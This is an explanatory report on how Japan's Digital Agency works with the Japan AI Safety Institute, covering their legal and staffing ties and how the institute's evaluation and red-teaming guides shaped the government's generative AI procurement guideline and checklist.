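# How Japan's Digital Agency works with the Japan AI Safety Institute

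## The two organisations and their formal ties since 2024

The Digital Agency is the Japanese body responsible for government information systems and digital policy. Its work includes writing the rules under which ministries buy and use generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request). The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) works out how to judge whether an AI system is safe and publishes guides on this for companies and public bodies. In Japanese it is called "AISI", an abbreviation its British counterpart also uses.

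The Digital Agency belongs directly to the Cabinet under Article 2 of its establishment act, which appears in the Cabinet Secretariat's *デジタル庁設置法*. J-AISI is more loosely organised. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) describes it as a "virtual organization" that spans many bodies with different rules for handling information.

The Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) links the two organisations and houses J-AISI's secretariat. It is a public body, legally separate from the ministries, but ministers set its objectives. IPA's founding act, as printed in the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) document *情報処理の促進に関する法律及び特別会計に関する法律の一部を改正する法律案 参照条文* (2025), gives it the general purpose of advancing information processing. Its tasks under the act include technical evaluation of information systems, to make them safe and reliable, and the publication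 of surveys. An institute for evaluating AI fits fairly easily within those tasks.

Hiramoto (2025), a senior official of both IPA and J-AISI, assigns strategy and policy to METI and the Digital Agency on a slide in *250625Digital ecosystem on the DPI*. The slide describes IPA as a "think tank for technology policy" and an implementing organisation. IPA has since changed its English name to Innovation Platform Agency, which J-AISI (2026) uses in its English slides, but has kept its Japanese name.

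### From the Hiroshima AI Process to February 2024

After their May 2023 summit in Hiroshima, the G7 governments began the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of talks on international rules for generative AI. They agreed on guiding principles and a code of conduct that October, and the United Kingdom hosted its AI Safety Summit in November. In December the G7 agreed on a comprehensive policy framework, and Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced that Japan would set up an AI safety institute. The government launched it on 14 February 2024, according to J-AISI's early slides, *AI Safety Institute (AISI)*. J-AISI (2025) describes the institute as the third of its kind, after the British and American ones.

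The institute launched about two months after it was announced. Outside experts whom METI consulted for its review of IPA's work in fiscal 2023 called this very fast for a government organisation. It probably helped that IPA could set up the first secretariat as five teams inside its existing Digital Infrastructure Center.

METI's launch notice, reproduced in the EU-Japan Centre's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), describes J-AISI as a joint effort of "relevant ministries and agencies, including the Cabinet Office". METI promised to contribute through IPA and the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology. The notice does not separately mention the Digital Agency, although the agency participated from the beginning. Later in 2024, the government's annual innovation strategy designated J-AISI as Japan's central institution for AI safety.

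Akiko Murakami has been director of J-AISI since 2024. J-AISI's slides *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について*, dated 1 July 2026, still list her in the post. She spent two decades at IBM Japan, first in its research laboratory and then in software development, before joining the insurer Sompo Japan in 2021. She is also group chief data officer at the insurer's parent company.

### Council, committee and secretariat

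Decisions about J-AISI pass through three levels.

A liaison council of the relevant ministries and research bodies is at the top. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across the government, runs it through its secretariat for science, technology and innovation. The council considers what the government's policy on AI safety should be, and J-AISI takes that policy as its starting point.

A steering committee below the council considers what the institute should work on and how. Murakami chairs it. Its members come from the partner research bodies and from the ministries, which send officials of division-head rank, senior enough to speak for a policy area but well below the minister. The committee reports plans and results to the council. In its first months, J-AISI intended the committee to meet monthly.

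The secretariat inside IPA then conducts surveys, drafts guides, carries out technical checks and deals with institutes abroad. It had five teams in 2024 and later added a sixth for the use of AI in industry. By July 2026, J-AISI had regrouped the six into three, for strategy and planning, evaluation research, and safety verification. J-AISI also has a working group in which companies try out safety evaluation in fields such as healthcare and robotics. Ministries can follow the group as observers.

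The Digital Agency takes part at the first two levels, as one ministry among many. Hiramoto (2024), in *241205AI safety initiative in Japan*, counted ten ministries and five related organisations in December 2024. The ministries of health, agriculture and land had joined by April 2025, when J-AISI gave the total as twelve ministries. J-AISI lists thirteen government bodies by name but counts the National Security Secretariat and the National Cybersecurity Office as one, since both belong to the Cabinet Secretariat. Hiramoto had counted the security secretariat and the cybersecurity office's predecessor separately. The Digital Agency is on every version of the list, including the one in the institute's first slides.

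On paper, the Digital Agency has the same seat on the council as the police agency or the defence ministry. The Cabinet Office also runs the council, so it helps set the agenda. METI has long been responsible for IPA and, with the communications ministry, publishes the AI Guidelines for Business, Japan's general guidance to companies on managing AI. J-AISI and METI jointly run the study group that keeps those guidelines up to date. J-AISI describes no equivalent joint secretariat with the Digital Agency in its report for fiscal 2025. The agency instead has authority over the rules that ministries follow when they buy AI.

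In the same report, J-AISI contrasts Japan with the United Kingdom, which put its institute inside a ministry so that policy and technical decisions could be made together. In Japan, the Cabinet Office and the ministries supply policy and directives, and the institute investigates and drafts on that basis. J-AISI writes that its governance is "multi-layered" because so many organisations are involved, and that this makes it hard to respond flexibly and promptly. J-AISI is an interested party, but the structure supports its complaint.

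### What joint oversight of IPA amounts to

J-AISI usually describes its secretariat as sitting within IPA, "under the jurisdiction of the METI and the Digital Agency". This is accurate but broad. A reader could easily conclude that the Digital Agency is one of J-AISI's two parent ministries, but the law defines the relationship more narrowly.

The legal basis appears in METI's *独立行政法人情報処理推進機構の令和６年度における業務の実績に関する評価*, its review of IPA for the fiscal year that ended in March 2025. An amendment to IPA's founding act took effect on 1 April 2025. Since then, under Article 59, the economy minister has shared the role of competent minister (the minister who sets a public body's objectives and judges its results) with the Prime Minister, for whom the Digital Agency does the work. They share the role only for the tasks in items 5, 9, 10 and 22 of Article 47(1) and work incidental to them.

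The joint oversight began more than a year after J-AISI was founded. METI alone reviewed fiscal 2024, the year J-AISI published its first guides, because that year came before the joint oversight began. The Digital Agency's name is still on the review's cover.

Competent ministers can influence a body like IPA by setting its medium-term objectives and grading it every year. METI and the Digital Agency jointly issued the April 2025 revision of METI's *独立行政法人情報処理推進機構 第五期中期目標* (2023), which sets IPA's objectives for the five years to March 2028. The annual review form has a box for matters on which the ministers should consider ordering improvements, and METI left this box empty for fiscal 2024.

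The fiscal 2024 review does not settle whether J-AISI's work falls within the Digital Agency's share. It places that work under the heading of digital architecture and digital infrastructure, but cites Article 47 in general as the heading's legal basis and does not assign J-AISI's work to a particular item. Under this heading, IPA reported the institute's guides, new working group and contacts abroad as achievements deserving special attention. METI gave the heading an A, but the reason it singled out was IPA's preparation for a new role in supporting next-generation semiconductors.

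If it does, the agency could help set the goals for IPA's hosting of J-AISI and assess the results. This influence over IPA would fall well short of a power to tell the institute what to put in a guide or which system to test. Those matters belong to the steering committee, where the agency is one of many members. At most, the documents support the conclusion that the agency has a voice in J-AISI's programme and a partial say over IPA.

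METI's authority over IPA is also more general than the Digital Agency's. METI's *商務情報政策局*, a list of the duties of the ministry's commerce and information bureau, assigns IPA's organisation and general operation to the bureau's General Affairs Division. The Digital Agency's responsible official in the fiscal 2024 review was its counsellor for data strategy, which suggests that the agency's interest centres on data, though a job title is weak evidence.

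### Hiramoto and the movement of staff

The best-documented personal link between the two organisations is Kenji Hiramoto, the Digital Agency's former head of data strategy. He came to government from the IT company NTT Data and advised METI and then the Cabinet Secretariat on information technology. He took the Digital Agency post in 2021 and has described it as effectively a chief data officer's job. In 2023 he moved to IPA to run its Digital Infrastructure Center, and when J-AISI opened at IPA in 2024, he became its secretary-general and one of its deputy directors. By July 2026 Suguru Nishimura had taken over as secretary-general, and Hiramoto remained a deputy director.

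Hiramoto had left the Digital Agency the year before J-AISI existed, and in the original design the head of the IPA centre was also secretary-general, so his appointment should not be read as the agency placing its own man at the institute. It did give J-AISI's secretariat a chief who knew from experience how the agency worked. Other ministries had comparable links. Hideyuki Teraoka, a deputy director in the first two years, had made his career in the communications ministry and had come from the government's cybersecurity centre.

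Below the leadership level, J-AISI lists three ways for ministries to take part: committee membership, concurrent posts and secondment. An official in a concurrent post works for the institute while keeping a job at the home ministry, whereas a seconded official transfers to the institute temporarily. J-AISI reported in June 2025 that its secretariat included many people on secondment from government and private companies, but it did not break them down by employer. Digital Agency staff can therefore be seconded to the institute, but no published figure shows how many have been, if any.

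### Guidance without regulatory power

J-AISI's mandate is to support the government by investigating AI safety, examining evaluation methods and drafting standards. It also acts as a hub, gathering information on what industry and universities are doing and bringing them together, and represents Japan among the AI safety institutes of other countries. J-AISI "is not an R&D organization", according to the first slides, and Hiramoto repeated this at the end of 2024. It draws on the research bodies among its partners for research and development.

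J-AISI's mandate does not make it a regulator. Its descriptions of its role mention no power to license an AI system, demand access to one, fine a developer or stop a ministry from buying a product. It works with developers by agreement, as in the memorandum of cooperation it signed with the American company Anthropic in October 2025. Companies also apply the AI Guidelines for Business voluntarily. A J-AISI guide becomes binding only if a body with the necessary authority makes it so, which is why it matters that the Digital Agency's procurement rules refer to the institute's evaluation guide.

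Article 16 of Japan's AI Act, which has been in full force since September 2025, provides for the state to investigate problems such as deepfakes and copyright infringement. J-AISI plans to give technical support to those investigations. It also plans to set up an environment for third-party evaluation of AI systems, including the potential for abuse of the most advanced models.

J-AISI had about 30 people for these tasks in March 2026, including part-timers. It put the American institute's staff at about 60 and the British institute's at about 200. The government's Basic Plan for AI, which the Cabinet adopted in December 2025, calls for roughly doubling J-AISI's staff immediately. J-AISI warns that a shortage of specialists and limits on civil service pay and conditions make recruitment difficult.

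## From the institute's first guides to the government procurement rules, 2024 to May 2025

From 2023, ministries used ChatGPT and similar services under an agreement among themselves and reported those uses to the government's AI Strategy Team. The procurement guideline, *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン* (2025), replaced the agreement, by then at version 2.1, on 27 May 2025. The inter-ministry board that adopted the guideline, デジタル社会推進会議幹事会, kept the agreement's task of tracking how ministries use generative AI and added rules on managing the risks and promoting wider use.

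J-AISI published its first two guides, both aimed at companies, while the agreement still applied.

### The evaluation guide

The first version of the evaluation guide, published in English as J-AISI's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2024), is dated 18 September 2024. Version 1.01, J-AISI's *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2024), followed a week later, and officials then used it for the procurement checklist.

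The guide is mainly for companies that develop AI systems or provide them to others. J-AISI wrote it for the managers who run that work and the executives who are responsible for safety and for finding the staff to handle it. Others may use it too, such as an organisation reviewing its own use of AI. J-AISI did not list government buyers among the intended readers.

To decide what an evaluator should look at, J-AISI started from the AI Guidelines for Business and added material from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore. It kept the points that relate to at least one of six values: human-centredness, safety, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. This produced ten "evaluation perspectives", which J-AISI does not consider exhaustive.

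| Perspective | What the evaluator looks for |
|---|---|
| Control of toxic output | The system withholds or refuses harmful content, such as help with terrorism or crime, and offensive language. |
| Prevention of misinformation, disinformation and manipulation | A mechanism exists for checking facts, and the system does not steer users into decisions against their interests. |
| Fairness and inclusion | Output is free of harmful bias and unjust discrimination, and all users can read it easily. |
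| High-risk use and unintended use | Safeguards protect people's safety and rights when the stakes are high, and limit the damage if someone uses the system for the wrong purpose. |
| Privacy protection | The system protects personal data, including data that an attacker might reconstruct from its training material. |
| Ensuring security | The system resists manipulation, leaks of confidential information, and unintended changes or shutdowns. |
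| Explainability | Users can see the grounds for an output, as far as is technically reasonable. |
| Robustness | Output stays stable despite typing errors, garbled text or hostile prompts. |
| Data quality | The data behind the system is accurate and balanced, and its origin is traceable. |
| Verifiability | Logs and technical records let an evaluator check how the system works and how its makers developed it. |

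Each perspective comes with sample risks and sample test questions. The guide covers systems built on large language models (LLMs), the models behind text-generating AI, and deals mainly with direct effects on users. J-AISI left wider social effects for later because experts still disagree about how to evaluate them. This limit matters more for a ministry than for most companies, because the user of a government system is often an official, while a bad answer may harm a citizen who never uses it.

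J-AISI expects most evaluation to take place in-house, under the managers responsible for the system. The developer checks the training data and then the model, and the provider checks the whole system after putting the model into an application. J-AISI also recommends using experts from outside the project, from the same organisation or another, because they are more likely to be objective. It treats third-party evaluation, which was still spreading in Japan, as a useful supplement. It advises evaluators to repeat their checks during development, provision and use, since a system's behaviour can change after release.

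### The red-teaming guide

J-AISI's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety*, dated 25 September 2024, covers red teaming in detail. In this evaluation method, testers attack a system as a hostile user would to see whether its defences hold. One standard attack is prompt injection, where the attacker feeds the system malicious instructions, either directly or hidden in material the system reads.

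The guide is for the same kinds of manager as the evaluation guide, in this case those involved in planning and conducting such tests. These managers form a team that includes experts on AI systems and people to plan and carry out the attacks. A company without enough suitable staff should bring in a third party. The first exercise should take place before release, and further exercises should follow periodically as needed.

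J-AISI divides red teaming into 15 steps, from setting up the team to following up on repairs. Testers write their risk scenarios using the ten evaluation perspectives, along with the system's architecture, how people use it and the information it has to protect. The page for J-AISI's *AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイド* (2024) describes a worked example added in March 2025. For the example, J-AISI carried out red teaming on a system that answers questions from a searchable document collection, and wrote up the procedure and the resulting documents.

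The procurement guideline mentions red teaming only briefly, as one example of how officials might test a system before release. The evaluation guide had much more influence on the guideline.

### Who has to follow the procurement guideline

The guideline, DS-920, is labelled "Normative", which means officials must follow it when they set up and manage government information systems. It applies to officials who buy, build, run or oversee text-generating AI. These include the CAIO, the senior official in each ministry responsible for its use of AI, and the "planner", who defines what a new system must do and leads its procurement. It binds ordinary staff indirectly, through the usage rules that their CAIO and the planner write.

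The guideline does not apply directly to vendors, so officials have to make them comply through tenders, contracts and supervision. The board only "expects" independent administrative agencies, including J-AISI's host, IPA, to act in line with it. Local governments may use it as a reference.

The board matched the planner's role to the "AI developer or AI provider" in the AI Guidelines for Business. J-AISI wrote its evaluation guide for those two groups, so the guide suits a ministry better than its list of intended readers suggests.

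Several kinds of system fall outside the rules entirely:

- systems that handle specially designated secrets under the 2013 secrecy law
- systems that handle important economic security information under a 2024 law
- systems that handle documents classed as secret under the government's records rules
- systems that handle sensitive information on matters such as national security or public order, or information that could become sensitive in this way

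The last exclusion is open-ended, and a ministry with police or defence work could read it broadly. The 2025 rules also cover only text generation. If a system produces both text and images, the rules apply to the text output. The board left image and video generators, and AI agents that carry out more advanced tasks, for a later revision.

The guideline applies in full to systems that ministries buy or use from fiscal 2026, which started in April 2026. It also covers tenders for that year's projects that ministries issued earlier. During fiscal 2025, officials had to follow the guideline as far as possible.

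### From the checklist to a tender

The procurement checklist is a spreadsheet with 29 requirements under 21 perspectives. Nineteen requirements are "basic items", which the planner should normally include in the tender specification. Three more become basic when the public will use the system, and another becomes basic when the system handles personal data, private matters or intellectual property. The remaining six are optional, and a bidder can earn extra points for meeting them.

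The planner first settles the system's purpose and analyses its risks, then selects the requirements that fit. A second sheet gives examples of measures that would satisfy each requirement and documents that bidders could use to support their claims to meet it. The planner decides which of these measures to write into the specification and which documents to request. If the checklist does not cover a problem found in the risk analysis, the planner should consider adding a requirement for it. Companies then submit proposals, and the planner assesses them against the specification. The requirements can also become scoring criteria where the ministry scores bids on quality as well as price, or runs a competition between proposals.

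Planners still need the government's general templates for IT procurement as well as the checklist, which covers only points specific to generative AI. Cloud services that handle confidential information should normally come from a government list of security-assessed services, but listed services must still meet the AI requirements. A separate contract checklist covers eight points, including who may reuse the ministry's prompts and what the vendor must do after an incident. It is based mainly on METI's contract guidance and the AI Guidelines for Business.

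The ministry continues to check the system after choosing a vendor. Before release, the planner prepares test scenarios and confirms that the system is stable and meets the expected quality. After release, the officials who run it monitor its output, for example by sampling usage logs. This broadly follows J-AISI's advice to evaluate repeatedly, although a ministry may leave some testing to the vendor.

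### What the checklist took from J-AISI

In a note on the checklist, the board names the AI Guidelines for Business and version 1.01 of J-AISI's evaluation guide among the checklist's sources. Perspectives 12 to 21 of the checklist are J-AISI's ten perspectives in their original order. Many of the guide's test questions reappear almost word for word, rephrased as measures that a vendor has taken. The definition of "generative AI system" is also based on the guide. This overlap is not evidence that J-AISI staff helped write the checklist.

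The drafters dropped "high-risk use" from the title of the fourth perspective and kept "unintended use"; the guideline has a separate test for high-risk projects. They also widened the privacy perspective to include intellectual property. In October 2025, the Digital Agency acknowledged in its slides, *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドラインについて* (2025), that the checklist still gave no examples of measures to protect intellectual property.

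Privacy testing is weaker in the checklist than in J-AISI's guide. The guide has four sample questions on privacy, including whether an outsider could recover personal data from the training material by analysing the system's inputs and outputs, and whether someone could identify a person by combining several answers. Of the four, the checklist keeps only the one about personal data in searchable documents. Its other privacy examples are a procedure for handling privacy breaches and compliance with data protection law. The checklist also keeps eleven of the guide's twelve sample questions on data quality, but omits the one about whether the data contains personal, confidential or copyrighted information that could cause legal problems. A bidder could therefore follow every privacy example in the checklist without testing whether the model leaks its training data.

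The first eleven perspectives have no direct counterpart among J-AISI's ten. Five concern the vendor as an organisation:

- adherence to the AI Guidelines for Business
- internal AI governance
- awareness of new technology
- readiness for incidents
- staff training

The other six concern the way it develops and runs the system:

- data handling
- quality assurance
- avoiding dependence on one vendor
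- managing model updates
- suitability for Japanese language and culture
- environmental impact

Some of this is close to J-AISI's thinking. The guide has a short passage on evaluating a company's policies and training, and refers readers to the AI Guidelines for Business for details. Vendor dependence is much more of a buyer's concern. As a basic item, the bidder must be able to identify the LLM it uses, including the version. Bidders get credit under the optional items if they can disclose hidden prompts and settings, let the ministry export its chat histories and prompt templates, or choose among several LLMs. All of these make it easier for a ministry to change supplier later, but they would do little to help someone evaluating only safety.

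### An example: preventing false output

A ministry might want a chatbot that answers staff questions from the ministry's manuals. Such systems often use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the software searches a set of documents and then writes an answer based on what it finds. The answer can be false because the manual is wrong, the search found the wrong page, or the model's answer doesn't match the page.

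Under this perspective, J-AISI aims for a system with a mechanism for checking the facts in its output. This becomes requirement 16 in the checklist, a basic item that requires the vendor to have measures in place to prevent false output. The table links each of the guide's sample checks to the evidence a bidder might supply.

| Sample check in J-AISI's guide | Example measure in the checklist | Example of evidence from the bidder |
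|---|---|---|
| Different LLM systems give answers with the same meaning to the same factual question. | The answers have the same meaning and are also correct. | A document with the test results |
| The output is relevant to the prompt. | The bidder measures and assesses this. | The score and the method of measurement |
| The search results are relevant to the prompt. | The bidder measures whether the output is relevant to the search results. | The score and the method of measurement |
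| The output is consistent with the search results. | The bidder measures and assesses this. | The score and the method of measurement |
| The search results agree in meaning with a reference answer. | The bidder measures and assesses this. | The score and the method of measurement |
| If the system authenticates its content, this works for varied prompts. | The bidder has the technology to provide this. | An explanation of how it works |
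| The searchable documents and reference answers are factual. | It is possible to confirm this. | A record of the check |

The first row improves on the guide, since two models can agree on the same mistake. The third row is weaker than the guide, because it compares the search results with the output, whereas J-AISI wanted to know whether the search had found material relevant to the question. A chatbot that finds the wrong manual and summarises it faithfully could do well on this check. Comparing the output with a reference answer might still catch the error, if the planner asks for it.

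In the chatbot tender, the planner could write requirement 16 into the specification and ask each bidder for test results on a set of questions about the manuals. The planner would also have to decide what result is good enough, because J-AISI asks only whether there is any "problem" with a score and the checklist has no pass mark. Two ministries could therefore apply the same requirement and accept very different error rates.

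If the chatbot served the public, users would also have to be able to tell its output from information written by a person, and the vendor would have to prevent it from improperly steering their decisions.

### How much discretion officials keep

J-AISI's evaluation guide is voluntary for companies in their ordinary business, but a company that wants a government contract may have to meet requirements drawn from it. If the company wins the contract, the specification and contract make those requirements binding. This is the procurement guideline's main practical effect on J-AISI's work. The guideline gives J-AISI no role in judging individual bids.

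The guide's perspectives became requirements that planners should normally include, while its detailed tests became examples that they may leave out. Bidders may also meet a requirement by a method that is not in the procurement checklist, which the Digital Agency's slides call a "support tool" for planners.

Officials may also drop or relax the requirements themselves. The board warns that applying every measure to a small trial could be excessive, and that a high-risk system may need additional ones. It suggests that an internal government system for searching large numbers of documents may not need the requirements on toxic and false output. The staff chatbot is similar to such a system. The exemption makes sense for a tool that only points officials to the right document, but it is harder to defend once the tool summarises the document, because a busy official may never open the original.

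A ministry that accepts a service's standard terms may have no specification to write. The planner then has to check that the ministry does not need any of the listed requirements and that the terms do not conflict with the checklists. If the ministry does need any of those requirements, the planner should consider negotiating a contract. Services open to anyone on standard terms are generally not allowed to handle confidential information.

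The Digital Agency can see some of these choices because planners report their intended systems, risk analyses and countermeasures to it as part of its general supervision of government IT projects. The agency can therefore notice a specification that leaves out too much, but the ministry decides what to include.

### Why the guideline cited an older version

The May 2025 guideline cites version 1.01 of the evaluation guide, from September 2024, rather than the newer version 1.10, J-AISI's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), dated 28 March 2025. In a footnote, the board called version 1.10 the latest and put off considering its changes until the next revision of the guideline.

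The board gave no reason for the choice in the footnote. Lack of time does not fully explain it, because the board cited version 1.1 of the AI Guidelines for Business, which also came out on 28 March. A better explanation may be that version 1.10 of the guide added perspectives on AI that handles images, while the procurement guideline covered only text. In its October 2025 slides, the Digital Agency proposed considering the newer guide together with a possible extension of the procurement guideline's scope.

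The guideline refers to a numbered version of J-AISI's guide, so J-AISI cannot change the procurement requirements by updating the guide. Officials have to review each update and decide what to adopt. J-AISI has since issued version 1.20, *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2026), dated 7 July 2026.

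## The Advisory Board and the revised rules, September 2025 to June 2026

The procurement guideline leaves each ministry to judge its own AI projects, but it also provides for expert advice from the Advanced AI Utilization Advisory Board. This board is separate from the inter-ministry board (デジタル社会推進会議幹事会) that adopts the guideline. The Advisory Board met on 18 September 2025, 13 January 2026 and 10 March 2026. At the March meeting, its secretariat presented a draft revision of the guideline, and the inter-ministry board adopted the final version on 12 June.

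### The Advisory Board and J-AISI's two roles

The Advisory Board's members are specialists in fields such as AI policy, risk management and cybersecurity, and can come from government or the private sector. Section 4.1.1 of the guideline gives them six tasks:

- keeping track of how ministries buy and use generative AI
- assessing projects that are likely to be high-risk, and advising on how to reduce the risks
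- collecting and sharing good practice
- collecting cases of serious AI failures and advising on how to prevent a repeat
- advising ministries on effective use, quality and value for money
- considering changes to the guideline

The Digital Agency acts as the secretariat. It also runs a consultation desk for ministries and convenes their CAIOs to tell them about the Advisory Board's discussions.

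J-AISI is a member and also takes part in the secretariat's work. Under the same section, the institute is expected to contribute its knowledge and capabilities, but the section does not reserve any task for it or call for it to test a ministry's system. The Digital Agency runs this body, whereas on J-AISI's own steering committee it is one ministry among many.

Neither the guideline nor the slides for the March meeting name J-AISI's representative, and the slides don't attribute any proposal or comment to the institute. J-AISI staff may have helped prepare the slides, since the institute has a role in the secretariat, but the slides name only the secretariat. As a member, J-AISI could also comment on how much of its own guidance ministries should adopt.

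### How a project reaches the Advisory Board

Suppose a ministry wants generative AI to help decide applications for business permits. After the planner analyzes the risks, the CAIO works with the planner to judge the risk level, using a short questionnaire called the high-risk assessment sheet. A wrong answer from the AI could stop a company from operating, so the result is "likely to be high-risk".

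The CAIO now has to report to the Advisory Board on the project's purpose and content, the measures to reduce risk, and the plans for maintaining quality once the system is running. The Advisory Board assesses the project and gives advice, but the guideline gives it no power to approve or block projects. The CAIO makes the final decision on whether the project counts as high-risk.

The final text makes this sequence clearer than the March draft did, by adding that the CAIO is to judge the risk level taking into account any consultation with the Advisory Board or the Digital Agency's desk. The CAIO's first assessment is therefore provisional. A CAIO who disagrees with the advice can still classify the project differently, and the guideline does not require an explanation.

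Reporting continues after the planning stage. If a project becomes riskier later, or officials discover only after building a system that it uses generative AI, the CAIO has to report any use that is likely to be high-risk. About once a quarter, the CAIO also sends the Advisory Board an overview of the ministry's generative AI systems. Serious failures, such as discriminatory output or false information that harms someone, require a report when they happen and another after the ministry has dealt with them.

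Even if a CAIO would prefer not to report an awkward project, the Advisory Board can ask for a report, and the ministry then has to provide one. The Digital Agency also shares with the Advisory Board what it learns about planned systems while supervising government IT projects. J-AISI may see some of this material through its work in the secretariat, but the guideline does not specify who handles it.

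### The high-risk test before and after the revision

The sheet had four questions in May 2025 and now has three, as the marked-up guideline shows.

| Subject | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Could negligence have serious effects, for example on people's rights, safety or property? | Could a flaw in the AI's output have serious effects? The examples now include harm to a company's business. |
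| Users | The public and other outsiders, staff of several ministries, or staff of one ministry | The general public, specific outsiders who can judge the output, staff of several ministries, or staff of one ministry |
| Sensitive data | Does the system store or learn from personal or confidential information, handle it without keeping it, or not handle it at all? | No question |
| Human review | Does someone judge whether the output is appropriate before using it? | The same question |

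The result is now high-risk if the task could have serious effects, the general public uses the system, or no person reviews the output. It is low-risk only if the task has limited effects, the users are officials or suitable outsiders, and someone reviews the output.

In the March slides, the secretariat proposed replacing the question about sensitive data with compulsory safeguards. It expected ministries to use AI with personal and confidential information more often, and said the old test rated such uses high-risk even when good safeguards kept the risk of a leak low.

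The final text partly does this. Planners have to provide access controls, keep logs and, according to a footnote, deal with the risk that a system learns one person's input and reveals it to someone else. The procurement checklist includes more specific protections only as examples, such as keeping confidential material out of answers to people who lack permission to see it. A staff tool that stores personal data can now be rated low-risk, so the Advisory Board might see it only in a quarterly overview. This is reasonable if ministries apply the safeguards well, but the Advisory Board loses a chance to check that they do.

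The revision also relaxed the test for some outside users. The old version classed local government staff and companies as "the public" and rated their use high-risk. The new version treats them like ministry staff if they know enough about AI risks or the work to judge the output.

In another respect the test became stricter. The old version could give a low risk rating to a tool with limited effects inside one ministry even if nobody checked its output. The secretariat proposed rating all unreviewed use as high-risk because it could not yet generalise about the effects of image generators and AI agents.

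The guideline illustrates the new test with three examples:

- An AI error changes the result of an administrative procedure and has a major effect, such as halting a company's business. The task alone makes this potentially high-risk.
- A person registered on a website uses an AI search and summary service, which narrows down the public services that fit their needs and leads them to the right page. The guideline treats the task as limited in effect, the person as a suitable outsider and the output as reviewed, so the result is low-risk.
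- A system writes and sends replies to emails without an official checking them. The task has limited effects and the users work in one ministry, but the lack of review makes it high-risk.

The website example is the least convincing. A suitable outsider must be able to judge an AI's answer, and registering on a site does not show that someone can. The best defence of the example is that the user ends up on an official page where they can check the answer. The inter-ministry board treats easy access to sources as relevant and warns officials against applying the questions mechanically. But if the AI leaves out a benefit the person could have claimed, they may never reach the page that would reveal the mistake.

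The question about review matters in the email example because the sheet classifies the system by the officials who use it, even though the emails may go to members of the public.

### What the revision took from J-AISI

In March the secretariat proposed using three pieces of J-AISI guidance: version 1.10 of the evaluation guide, the *AI Incident Response Approach Book*, and a guidebook for CAIOs with an accompanying manual.

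The evaluation guide had the widest effect. The secretariat planned to use version 1.10 mainly to update the procurement checklist, and the inter-ministry board used it that way. The checklist now has 33 requirements, up from 29, and cites version 1.10 as the source of sample measures for 13 of them. One measure covers image generators, which the 2025 rules left out. If a user asks for pictures of people in a certain occupation, the system should not favour a particular sex, age group or race.

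Version 1.20 came out before most of the revised rules took effect, so the checklist was soon a version behind again.

The update did not fix the weakness in privacy testing. The checklist still attributes only one privacy measure to J-AISI's guide, which covers personal data in searchable documents. None of the five example measures under the privacy requirement involves a bidder testing whether an outsider could extract personal data from the training material. The inter-ministry board did add two requirements on intellectual property, where the Digital Agency had acknowledged a gap, and relied on guidance from METI and the Agency for Cultural Affairs for both.

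From the incident response book, the secretariat wanted material on observability, meaning how well people can see what a system is doing, and control, meaning how well they can intervene. Control became requirement 27, under which the vendor has to be able to contain an incident quickly and restore the system. The checklist gives three example measures, all from J-AISI's book:

- switching immediately to another version or another model if someone has tampered with the original
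- removing malicious training data or retraining the model
- providing an isolated control interface that still works when the rest of the system does not

The requirement and its measures are the same in the March proposal and the final checklist. Planners should normally include the requirement when a system needs to be highly reliable, but they have to decide which systems those are.

Observability is harder to trace. The March slides listed a planned addition to the guideline's procurement section, but the final revision history lists only control for that section. Under that section, planners are to obtain information about a system's model, architecture and performance, and to seek details of its training data where reasonable. This would help with observability, but the text does not link it to J-AISI.

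The CAIO guidance had a narrower and rather unexpected effect. The secretariat proposed taking what was needed from the guidebook and the manual, which was still a draft in March. The final checklist cites the manual under new requirement 12, on software design. Under that requirement, the vendor must be able to build the system so that the ministry can easily change suppliers.

Two of the four example measures come from J-AISI's manual. One is to use standard interfaces and keep the components loosely connected. The other is to put a layer between the application and the model, so that the ministry can replace the model without rebuilding everything. The remaining two come from the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), one of J-AISI's partners. The guideline's sections on CAIOs' duties do not cite J-AISI's guidance.

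### How the fairness requirement changed

The revision made a small but important change to the wording of the fairness requirement, which planners should normally include when the general public will use a system. The versions below are translations, and the 2025 wording comes from the changes marked in the March slides.

| Version | What the vendor has to ensure |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | The system's output contains no harmful bias or unjust discrimination. |
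| March 2026 proposal | The vendor has input and output restrictions or similar measures against harmful bias and unjust discrimination. |
| June 2026 | The vendor has output restrictions or similar measures against harmful bias and unjust discrimination. |

The secretariat was rewriting requirements that did not make clear when a vendor had met them. The new requirement is easier to check, because no vendor can prove that a system will never produce a biased answer. It is also easier to meet, since a filter that sometimes fails could satisfy the June wording but not the May wording.

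The example measures therefore matter more than before, because a planner needs a way to check whether the restrictions work. Most of these measures come from J-AISI's guide. One is to test whether an answer changes with a person's characteristics when it should not.

The checklist may overstate J-AISI's contribution in places. It cites the evaluation guide for a measure that has the vendor check for unfair bias and explain whether laws may restrict the model's output on certain subjects. But in March the secretariat presented the advice on such restrictions as an addition to suit the government's uses.

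### J-AISI's share compared with other sources

J-AISI appears to be a minor source in the guideline's main text, which names it only in section 4.1.1 and in a footnote on the checklist. The revision removed another reference to J-AISI by taking the definition of "generative AI system" from the AI Guidelines for Business instead of J-AISI's evaluation guide.

Eight of the ten definitions come from the business guidelines, as does a full page of principles for officials to follow. A separate passage covers the communications ministry's guideline on AI security and includes a table of defences against prompt injection and attacks that overload a system.

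However, J-AISI appears under more requirements than any other main source in the procurement checklist's reference sheet, which lists the sources of the example measures.

| Source | Requirements with at least one measure from this source, out of 33 |
|---|---|
| J-AISI's three documents | 15 |
| AIST's guideline on generative AI quality | 9 |
| AI Guidelines for Business | 7 |
| Digital Agency's guidebook on text-generating AI | 5 |
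| Communications ministry's AI security guideline | 1 |

These counts are only a rough guide to influence. Requirement 1 covers the common principles of the business guidelines as a whole. The security guideline appears under only one requirement but contributes to 12 of its 19 detailed measures, compared with four for J-AISI's evaluation guide.

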